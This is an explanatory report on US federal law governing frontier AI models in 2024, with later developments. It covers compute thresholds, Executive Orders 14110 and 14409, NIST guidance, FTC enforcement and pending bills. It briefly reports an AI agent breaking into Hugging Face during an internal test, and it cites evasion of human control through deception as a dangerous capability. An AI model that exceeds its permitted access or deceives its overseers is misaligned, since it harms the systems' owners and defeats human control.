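# US federal law on frontier AI in 2024: safety rules, mandatory disclosure and liability

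## Frontier AI and the ways a federal rule can bind a company

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the moment, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. As of 31 December 2024, no US federal statute set safety duties for the companies that build them. Those companies did have to answer one federal demand for information, a Commerce Department survey whose answers the government kept confidential. Congress had written no liability rule specific to AI, so anyone injured by an AI system had to rely on older law, most of it state law.

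According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills containing the term "artificial intelligence" since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those laws were provisions inside spending or defense bills. None gave a regulator broad authority over AI development. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, arguably the most expansive, set up a coordinating office and committees inside the government and supported research institutes.

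Other documents did address the companies in 2024, including a presidential order, draft regulations, federal guidelines and public promises. People often called all of this "AI regulation", but companies could ignore much of it without consequence.

### What counts as a frontier model

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include letting a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control through deception. The word "could" matters because many of the proposed precautions apply before anyone knows what a model can do. The paper therefore advises regulators to assume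 that the next generation of leading models might qualify. It also acknowledges that the definition is too imprecise to put into a regulation.

In a simpler usage, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, whether or not it is dangerous.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used its own term, "dual-use foundation model". The order's text in the Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), works across a wide range of contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model still meets the definition if it has safeguards that stop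 users from reaching its dangerous abilities.

Nobody can apply that test from a model's specifications alone, so the order set numerical thresholds to use until the Commerce Department chose better ones. Reporting duties would apply to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The lower threshold seems inconsistent with the definition, since a model trained almost entirely on genetic sequences is hardly "applicable across a wide range of contexts".

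### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

The 10^26 figure refers to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, not the speed of the chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which at full speed performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. At that rate, ten thousand A100s would need roughly a year to reach 10^26. The order also covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second, which could in theory reach 10^26 in under twelve days. Real training runs take longer because chips do not always run at full speed.

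Training compute gives lawmakers a rough guide to what a model can do. Researchers have found regular relations, known as scaling laws, between training compute and the size of a model's errors, and models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler's practical arguments are at least as important. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. The calculation costs little, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Since compute costs money, a high threshold also spares small firms. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticizes this convenience, arguing that officials came to define the frontier by what goes into a model instead of by its observed effects because they could count compute and connect it to chips and licenses.

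Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, makes the fullest case against compute thresholds. She points out that no government had explained why it chose its number, 10^26 operations in the United States and 10^25 in the European Union, and that in mid-2024 no deployed model met the American threshold. Small models were also overtaking much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. She also objects that the rules don't specify how to count the operations.

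Heim and Koessler accept that there is no standard way to count compute. They would count only pre-training, the single large run that produces the base model, while a recital to the EU's AI Act also includes later fine-tuning. They cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in compute, yet fine-tuning usually used about 1% of the pre-training total. On those 2024 figures, a developer could add a great deal of capability while barely raising the compute count on which the law depends.

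Hooker's examples are strongest against a threshold that stays fixed for years, because better data and methods let later models do more with less compute. They are weaker against the claim that, among models of the same generation, those trained with the most compute should be examined first. Whether a compute threshold is suitable also depends largely on what happens to a company that crosses it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute as a "very imperfect proxy" that should never decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler agree, and want it only as a first filter that brings a model to the government's attention. Executive Order 14110 used compute this way, since a company above 10^26 operations had to report but could still release its model. A crude measure seems good enough for that purpose, provided that somebody keeps revising it.

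Compute thresholds have to be revised over time, because training compute was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. In May 2025 the Congressional Research Service could identify only one model above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3, which was released that February. On public estimates, then, no model on the market at the end of 2024 had crossed the federal threshold, though the order still applied to companies that planned to cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the lower European threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, concludes from its own projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

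President Trump's later Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, uses the term "covered frontier model" but sets no compute figure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a classified testing process is to identify such models by their cyber capabilities. This measures the danger more directly than a compute figure would, but a company cannot tell from its own records whether it is covered. Under the Federal Register text of the order, developers can therefore ask the government, and the director of the National Security Agency decides.

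### Federal instruments in order of legal force

A binding rule is one that a named party must obey and that a court or agency can enforce with a penalty or an order. Federal AI policy comes in six forms, and only some of them can produce binding rules.

A federal statute ranks below only the Constitution. Congress passes it, and the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto. It binds whomever Congress names in it. Only a later statute can repeal it, though a court can strike it down as unconstitutional. Congress sets the consequences of breaking it, which may include fines, court orders, prison or lawsuits by the people harmed. Some statutes place no duties on companies. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022, for example, required federal agencies to list their own uses of AI.

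The next kind of rule is the final regulation, which an agency issues under a power that Congress has given it. The agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and then publishes the final text. A final regulation binds companies much as a statute does, and violations carry the penalties set in the statute that authorizes it. Export controls on advanced chips work this way. To repeal a regulation, an agency generally has to repeat the procedure and give reasons that will survive in court, so a new president cannot end it immediately. Courts can annul a regulation if the agency exceeded its power under the statute, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress can also overturn a regulation.

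An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Order 14110 gave more than 100 instructions to over 50 of them. An order can bind a private company only when the president uses a power Congress has granted. For its reporting duties, Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president, among other things, demand information from industry for the national defense. An agency head who disregards an order answers to the president. Outsiders usually have no remedy, and section 13 of Order 14110 states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. The main weakness of executive orders is that they are easy to revoke. President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and its reporting requirements lapsed with it.

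A proposed rule is a draft regulation that an agency publishes for comment. A company can disregard it without breaking the law, and the agency can withdraw it or never finish it. It can still change behavior, since companies prepare for rules they expect. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to "propose regulations" that would make cloud providers report when foreign customers trained large models, but it set a deadline only for the proposal.

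Agency guidance is advice that a company can disregard without being fined, and the agency can rewrite or drop it at any time. The main example in AI is the Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department body that writes standards and does not regulate. Guidance can still gain legal force from other sources. Order 14110 told NIST to write guidelines for red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously, and required companies to report their results in tests that followed those guidelines. A court may also consider guidance when it asks what a careful company would have done.

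A voluntary commitment binds a company least. It is a public promise that no law obliges the company to make or keep, and the company can withdraw it at any time. If the company breaks the promise, the usual consequence is embarrassment, unless another law applies, such as the ban on deceiving consumers. A request from the president is not binding either. Order 14409 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it, but a developer that declines has not broken any rule.

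### Federal law, state law and preemption

States can make their own laws without permission from Congress, but the Constitution gives federal law priority where the two conflict. This displacement of state law is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, or a court can find that a state law obstructs a federal one or enters a field that Congress has taken over entirely. Without a federal statute, there is usually no basis for preemption. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so President Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directs agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and attach conditions to federal funds.

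Tort law, which covers injuries from careless acts and defective products, is mostly made by state judges and legislatures. Federal courts hear many of these suits, typically when the parties come from different states, but they have had to apply state law since the Supreme Court held in 1938 that there is no general federal common law. So although there was no federal liability rule for AI in 2024, AI companies still faced fifty bodies of state law, none written with AI in mind. A new federal statute could therefore reduce AI companies' legal obligations if it preempted state law and put little in its place.

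### Four questions and three kinds of law

To tell whether a document binds a frontier developer, it is enough to know whom it covers, what it requires, who enforces it, and what the penalty is for violating it.

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act does not bind companies, because its duties fall on federal agencies. NIST's guidelines describe what developers should do, but NIST does not enforce them. The reporting duty in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 did bind companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or showed an intent to. They had to report to the Commerce Department on their training, on who held the model weights (the parameters of the finished model) and on red-team results. Section 4.2 has no penalty of its own, so the penalty came from the Defense Production Act.

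The order required companies to report red-teaming results, but people often misread it as requiring the tests themselves. Heim and Koessler, for example, at one point describe it as requiring companies to "conduct red-teaming". Until NIST's guidance existed, companies had to report the results of tests "that the company has conducted". On that wording, a company that had run no tests could say so and comply.

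Rules differ in what they do as well as in their force. Safety law applies before harm and sets conditions on building or releasing a product, such as a test it must pass. Disclosure law requires a company to give information to the government in confidence or to the public. Liability law applies after harm and decides who pays. Suppose a criminal uses a new model to break into a hospital's network. Safety law might have required the developer to test the model for hacking ability and hold it back if the results were bad. Disclosure law might have required the developer to tell the government or the hospital what its tests found. Liability law would determine whether the hospital can recover its losses from the developer.

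The three kinds of rule overlap. The prospect of a lawsuit can make a company more careful beforehand, and published test results can become evidence in court, though a confidential survey is much less likely to. Reform proposals do not always cover all three. Anderljung and colleagues call for safety standards, reporting that gives regulators a view of development, and mechanisms that secure compliance with the standards, but their building blocks do not include compensation for people harmed by a model.

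## Safety law: what federal statutes required before a frontier model was released

Safety laws for dangerous products usually combine some of these five parts:

- a license or approval, which the maker needs before it can sell the product
- required tests, which the maker or an outsider has to carry out
- a binding standard, which the product has to meet
- a power to halt or recall, which lets an agency stop sales or take the product off the market
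- incident reporting, a duty to tell an authority when the product has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm

The Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and can ground the aircraft later if a fault appears. The Food and Drug Administration lets a company sell a new drug only after clinical trials show it is safe and effective, and the company must then keep reporting serious side effects.

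A safety law does not need all five parts. Carmakers, for example, certify themselves that their cars meet federal standards, without waiting for government approval, but the government can order a recall. In 2024, no federal statute applied any of the five parts to frontier models as such. Congress had passed several laws on AI, but they imposed duties on the government itself.

### The AI statutes in force in 2024

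The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 mostly organizes research. It created a coordinating office, research institutes and an advisory committee that produced more than 30 reports between 2022 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Executive Order 14110 later borrowed the act's legal definition of AI. The act required NIST to write a risk management framework but made the framework voluntary.

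The AI in Government Act of 2020 covers federal agencies' own use of AI. It created a center in the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing and property agency, to help other agencies adopt AI. It also required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies, to advise them on removing barriers to AI and reducing discriminatory effects.

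The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 required agencies to inventory their own AI uses and OMB to develop a way to ensure that federal AI contracts protected privacy, civil rights and government data. The contract terms bound only developers that sold to the government, and did not govern what those developers released to everyone else.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, best known for subsidizing semiconductor factories, directed science agencies to support AI research and help develop technical standards for safe and trustworthy AI. A technical standard is an agreed way of doing or measuring something, and companies are free to ignore it unless another law makes it compulsory.

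These four laws account for most of what Congress had done on AI in general. The Congressional Research Service counted fewer than 30 AI laws in total, and the rest include narrower measures, such as AI training for federal purchasing staff and provisions on AI in airport safety. None of them prohibited any use of AI or covered the training or release of a general-purpose model.

Agencies were slow to carry out even the duties Congress and the president had given them. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies that had not fully met federal AI requirements. It still listed 31 as open in May 2025.

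Some of this restraint toward companies was deliberate. In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force published 89 recommendations and favored leaving AI to each sector's existing regulators and moving in small steps. That approach suits a medical device or a lending program, which already has a regulator, but a general-purpose model belongs to no single sector, so no agency was responsible for it before release.

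### What Executive Order 14110 added

President Biden's October 2023 order went further than any of these statutes, but it mainly gave tasks to agencies. Apart from the reporting duties in section 4.2, its most important provisions for frontier models cover guidelines, critical infrastructure and the government's own use of AI.

Section 4.1 of the order gave NIST 270 days to write several sets of guidelines, including a generative AI supplement to its risk framework, secure development practices for dual-use foundation models, and procedures for red-team testing. The Energy Department had the same 270 days to plan tools for testing whether a model could help someone create nuclear, biological or chemical threats. This was useful groundwork for any law that would require testing, but the order did not require developers to use the guidelines or tools.

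Section 4.3 was the part of the order closest to a binding safety rule. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to work NIST's framework into safety guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, White House officials were to coordinate steps toward making all or part of them mandatory. Such a rule would have bound a power company that used an AI system, but not the system's developer. If Homeland Security met its deadline, the 240 days ended in late December 2024, leaving only about four weeks to issue a rule before President Trump revoked the order.

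The government had something like a binding standard for some of its own uses of AI. In March 2024 OMB's director, Shalanda Young, sent agencies memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Each agency had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer. Agencies that used AI in ways that affected people's safety or rights also had to follow minimum practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using the system. The memorandum governs only agencies' own use of AI, creates no obligations for the public, and excludes AI inside national security systems.

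A companion memorandum, M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), covered purchasing. According to the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024), agencies that bought AI had to manage its risks and performance while keeping the market competitive. This gave the government some influence over developers, because it could ask for test results before signing a contract, and a developer that wanted the contract would probably supply them. The developer could still sell an untested model to the public. The Trump administration replaced both memoranda in April 2025.

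### Why NIST and the AI Safety Institute could not stop a release

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, describes how an organization can identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems. It has no pass mark, so two companies could both follow it carefully and reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model. NIST cannot license models, inspect developers or fine them for ignoring the framework.

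Parts of the framework became binding on federal agencies because the order drew some of OMB's minimum practices from it. Parts might later have become binding on infrastructure operators too. No agency had the power to make the framework binding on frontier developers, so for them it remained advice.

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023 to test advanced models and develop methods for testing them. Congress had passed no statute creating it, so it had no powers beyond those NIST already had. It could examine a model before release only if the developer agreed, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in August 2024. If its testers found something alarming, they could tell the company and other parts of the government, but they could not delay the release. Because no statute had created the institute, the Commerce Department was able to rename it and change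 its priorities in 2025 without a vote in Congress.

### A dangerous model released in October 2024

Suppose that in October 2024 an American company finishes training a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. Its testers find that the model can discover unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them, but the company releases it anyway.

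The order almost certainly covered this model. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model mentions "powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". But meeting the definition did not make the release illegal.

In 2024, a company needed no federal license to release a frontier model, and no agency issued such licenses. Federal law did not require the company to test the model, so it could release one without knowing anything about its hacking ability. No binding federal standard set a level of cyber ability above which a model had to stay off the market. NIST's guidelines might have helped the company measure the danger, but the company decided how much danger to accept.

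The government's lack of power to halt the release matters most in this case, because officials might have known about the danger. Section 4.2 required the company to report test results on software vulnerabilities to the Commerce Department. After reading them, officials could have urged the company to wait or warned software makers and infrastructure operators, but they could not have ordered a delay. President Biden might have tried an emergency order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 statute he had used as a basis for the planned rules on cloud providers' foreign customers. That statute covers dealings in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, so using it to stop an American company from releasing a model to American customers would have been legally doubtful.

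How useful a recall power would have been depends on how the model was released. If customers reach the model through the company's servers, the company can switch it off within minutes. If the company has published the model weights, anyone can keep a copy, so a recall order would come too late and only a check before release would have helped.

If criminals had used the model two weeks later to break into a hospital and copy its patient records, federal health-privacy law would generally have required the hospital to report the breach. The developer had no comparable duty, and its reports to the Commerce Department did not cover harm done with the model after release. The government might therefore have learned of the attack from the hospital without learning which model the attackers had used.

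A federal agency considering a frontier model for its own use was better protected than a hospital considering the same model, because OMB memorandum M-24-10 gave agencies rules for managing the risk. The company that released the model could still have faced consequences under laws not written for AI, for instance if it had lied to customers about its test results or if the hospital had sued. None of those laws required the company to get permission before release.

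### The five parts in December 2026

As of early December 2026, federal law still applies none of the five parts to frontier models. The closest thing to a testing regime is the classified cyber testing under President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which is voluntary for developers. Under Section 3(c), this part of the order may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The binding cyber defense directives that the order provides for apply only to the government's own systems.

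If the company in the example released its model in December 2026, the government would be better able to measure the danger, because the National Security Agency now helps run the testing. But the company could refuse to hand over the model. It would also no longer have to report its test results to the Commerce Department, because that duty ended when Order 14110 was revoked.

The accord that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September 2026 did not change the law either. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but it is voluntary. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting were all still proposals on 4 December, and there was no clear consensus on which could reach a final bill.

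Several pending bills would add the missing requirements. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would come close to requiring a license. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before release, and could generally release it only after acting on the agency's recommendations. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, so an understaffed agency would in effect approve models by default.

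The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require independent audits and incident reports. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", even if the company uses the model only internally.

The reference to internal use matters because a model can do damage before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. The test involved an unreleased model, so a law that applied only at release would not have covered it. Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and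 to report serious incidents within 15 days. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach.

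## General federal law applied to AI products

Congress had passed no safety law for frontier models by the end of 2024, but many people in Washington denied that this left a gap, because fraud and discrimination were already illegal whether a person or a computer program carried them out. In April 2023 the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and two other agencies declared that their powers applied to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". Ten agencies signed a similar statement a year later. *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, published in June 2024 by the think tank Center for American Progress with the group Governing for Impact, quotes both statements and a bipartisan Senate working group that wanted consumer-protection and civil-rights law applied to AI developers as well as users.

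AI has no exemption from general federal law, but whether that law is enough is disputed. The Congressional Research Service reports that opponents of new regulation think agencies can deal with the risks using their existing powers. The Center for American Progress made more than 80 recommendations for using those powers, but it still wanted new legislation and did not assess how its recommendations would fare in court. Agencies themselves had done little to identify their powers. When the White House asked them in 2020 to list their powers over AI, only the Department of Health and Human Services replied in detail.

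### The FTC and unfair or deceptive practices

The FTC has the widest reach of the consumer agencies. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most of the economy. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to them. This can include a company breaking a promise about its own conduct. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

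The FTC mostly enforces Section 5 one company at a time. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone, so it seeks an order telling the company what to stop doing. A company that breaks the order can face fines of more than $50,000 per violation.

In September 2024 the FTC announced five such cases together under the name Operation AI Comply (FTC, 2024). The FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and employed no attorneys. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and to stop claiming without evidence that it could replace a professional.

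Three other businesses sold online storefronts and promised that AI would help make them profitable. The FTC alleged that Ascend Ecom had cost its customers at least $25 million and FBA Machine more than $15.9 million, and that Ecommerce Empire Builders took as much as $35,000 from people who bought its stores. Federal courts temporarily halted all three businesses and put them under the control of receivers. The FTC won permanent bans in the Ascend and Ecommerce Empire Builders cases in mid-2025, according to a later addition to Werner (2024), *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes*. These were ordinary get-rich-quick cases that the FTC could have brought even if the sellers had never mentioned AI.

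The fifth company, Rytr, sold a writing assistant that could turn a few words from a subscriber into an unlimited number of detailed customer reviews, with specifics the subscriber had never supplied. This case differed from the others because the FTC did not claim that Rytr had lied to its own customers. Inside Global Tech's *FTC Announces New Enforcement Actions on Marketing of AI-Enabled Products* (2024) explains that the FTC's theory was that Rytr had given other people the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. The settlement barred Rytr from selling any review-writing service but did not require it to pay anything.

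The commissioners approved the Rytr case by three votes to two and the other four unanimously. One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, objected to treating a generative AI tool as illegal just because someone might use it for fraud. The FTC made the order final in December 2024. A year later, with Ferguson as chair, it set the order aside, citing President Trump's AI Action Plan.

The Rytr case came closest to holding the maker of a general AI tool responsible for what its users did, but the FTC relied on Rytr's offering review writing as a named feature. Any general chatbot could write a fake review in 2024, and the same theory probably would not have worked against a developer that never advertised that use.

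According to an FTC complaint, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used AI facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched or accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods. The FTC called this unfair because Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm, such as testing the system's accuracy. The December 2023 order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and made it delete the images and any algorithms built from them. The FTC did not charge the companies that had supplied the software.

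### Cars, medical devices, robocalls, credit and hiring

Federal law did not require incident reporting for frontier models in 2024, but it did require something similar for vehicles. Since 2021, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and advanced driver assistance. In 2024, companies had one day to report a serious crash, such as a fatal one, if the system had been in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The deadline became five days in 2025. In September 2024, Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty because its first reports of a San Francisco crash left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

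The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI software that is intended to diagnose or treat disease, because the law counts such software as a medical device. Most makers of AI devices get clearance by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA had authorized about 1,000 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2024, most of them for reading medical images. That December it issued final guidance on AI software that changes after it is authorized. A maker can submit a plan for future updates along with the device, and if the FDA accepts the plan, updates that follow it do not need a new review.

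In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers therefore need a person's consent before using one in a robocall, and people who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 or more per call. A few weeks earlier, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice had urged New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary. The FCC fined the political consultant behind it $6 million under a separate law against faking caller ID, but neither law placed any duty on the company whose software cloned the voice.

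The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give the specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that this duty applies even when the lender uses a model too complex to explain. The bureau's interpretation gave lenders a strong reason not to use such models for credit decisions.

Federal discrimination law also applies to hiring software. In 2023 iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, paid $365,000 to settle an Equal Employment Opportunity Commission case over software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. In July 2024 a federal judge let a job applicant proceed with claims against Workday, a software vendor, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent when its tools screened candidates. Federal enforcement narrowed in April 2025, when President Trump told agencies to give low priority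 to cases that rely on a practice's unequal effects without proof of intent.

### Models without a declared use

All of these rules depend on somebody using AI for a particular purpose or making a false claim about it. In 2024, lenders, employers, callers and device makers all had legal duties that they could not avoid by blaming the software. But the developer of a general-purpose model, which can suggest a diagnosis, draft a rejection letter and write a robocall script, usually has none of these roles. A bank's use of the model does not make its developer a lender, and if the developer does not market the model for medical use, the FDA will often have no device to review.

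Workday is only a partial exception, because it sold software for hiring. The more a developer tailors a model to a regulated task, the more likely the rules for that task are to apply to the developer. Customers in regulated industries can also ask for test results before they buy, which gives the developer some reason to test. But they will usually ask about their intended use, so a bank checking for lending bias has little reason to ask whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon.

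AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* correctly points out that agencies already have authority over specific applications of AI. That authority leaves gaps, because the most serious risks of frontier models either arise before any application, as when a model misbehaves during training, or come from users whom no sector regulator supervises. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI as companies, the way financial regulators supervise banks, because rules for particular models or uses may miss these risks. No federal agency had that power over AI developers in 2024.

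### Why agencies could not simply stretch old statutes

An agency could have tried to claim authority over frontier models by reading its statute more broadly, but two lines of Supreme Court decisions made this risky.

The first is the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency claiming a power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. The Court was especially suspicious because the Environmental Protection Agency had found a sweeping new power over electricity generation in an old, little-used provision, and because Congress had repeatedly declined to create a similar program. A federal license for frontier models based on a statute from 1914 or 1950 would have had the same weaknesses.

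The doctrine applies when an agency claims unusual power, so it did not affect most of the enforcement described above. An agency that sues a company for lying about its chatbot is following a plain instruction from Congress.

The second is *Loper Bright*, the June 2024 decision that ended the *Chevron* doctrine. Under that doctrine, which dated from 1984, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Now, as Crowell & Moring's *The Supreme Court's Double Hammer to Agencies* (2024) explains, judges must set aside a rule that does not rest on the "best" reading of the statute. An agency's reasoning can still persuade them, and Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion.

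Lawyers disagreed about how much the end of *Chevron* deference would matter for AI. Bullock (2024), in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, recounts that Justice Elena Kagan worried during oral argument that ending *Chevron* would make it harder for the government to respond to AI. Amon (2024), in *The End of Chevron Deference Risks Stifling AI Regulation*, expected more legal challenges to agencies with broadly defined powers, and expected judges to rule on technical details they may not understand. Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin (2024), in *After Chevron*, warned against overstating the decision's effects.

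How firmly existing law applies to AI depends on the rule. The duty to explain a credit denial comes almost directly from the statute, so a court can uphold it without deferring to an agency. The FCC's ruling that AI voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 depends a little more on interpretation. In a 2025 case about unsolicited fax advertisements, which the act also covers, the Supreme Court held that trial courts are not bound by the FCC's reading of the act when people sue under it. A judge could therefore now decide that an AI voice is not "artificial", though that seems unlikely given the ordinary meaning of the word. An agency that wanted to license frontier models would have been in a much weaker position, because it would have needed a court to find that power in words written for something else.

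### The search for existing power over frontier models

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, asked whether the government could track and license advanced chips, the training of frontier models and their release without a new statute. They reviewed eleven groups of powers, deliberately including far-fetched ones. Their short answer was "no", although they thought several statutes could do part of the job.

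The Defense Production Act allows the president to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for the national defense. Bullock and colleagues write that the government could, in theory, reserve chips for developers that met its safety conditions. But no president had used the allocation power since the Cold War. Even during the Covid-19 pandemic, officials mainly used the act to prioritize government orders for masks and ventilators.

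Weapons laws were hard to apply to AI models, though they seemed relevant to the worst risks. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, and an advanced model might work out some of that information by itself. The Energy Department could try to require permits for such models, but a court might strike down the requirement as an unconstitutional restraint on speech. Another statute makes it a crime to knowingly help a foreign state or an organization develop biological weapons, and lets the government sue to prevent it. Cases under that law have typically involved people who possessed dangerous agents or were suspected of possessing them. A developer probably does not "knowingly" assist anyone by releasing a general-purpose model that it knows some unknown customer might misuse.

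Federal contracts offered a more practical route. The president can set conditions for government purchasing if they are reasonably connected to economy and efficiency, so a standard contract clause could have required safety testing. A developer could avoid the clause by turning down federal money. Bullock and colleagues suggest also barring contractors from doing business with developers that ignored the conditions, and think courts would probably allow it. That seems optimistic, because by early 2023 three federal appeals courts had refused to let President Biden use the same purchasing statute to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated.

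The memo also rates the FTC among the more promising options, partly because of its record on data security. For years the FTC had argued that careless handling of customer data was an unfair practice. Most of those cases ended in settlements that required better security and outside audits. In several, the company had to delete models built from illegally collected data. The FTC could try the same approach with developers that release models without adequate safety work.

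The imaginary company released its model in October 2024 knowing that it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. If the company had described the model honestly, the FTC would have had little basis for a deception case. In an unfairness case, the FTC could have argued that attacks on hospitals were a likely result and that patients could not avoid them. The company would have replied that the same ability helps defenders repair their software, and this benefit outweighs the harm. The FTC can ask a court for an injunction before anyone is hurt, so a lawsuit might have delayed the release, but only if a judge accepted a new legal theory at short notice.

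In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC data-security order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required a reasonable security program without telling the company what to do. An order to test models "reasonably" could meet the same objection, because there is no agreed standard for frontier AI safety. Some commentators quoted in the memo call Section 5 an "awkward tool" for national-security risks such as weapons development, which the FTC has not traditionally handled.

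### The FTC since 2024

President Trump made Ferguson chair of the FTC in January 2025, and the agency kept bringing cases over misleading claims. One was against Cleo AI, an app that used an AI classifier to decide how much cash to advance to users. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims*, the FTC alleged that Cleo AI misled people about the amount and timing of the advances.

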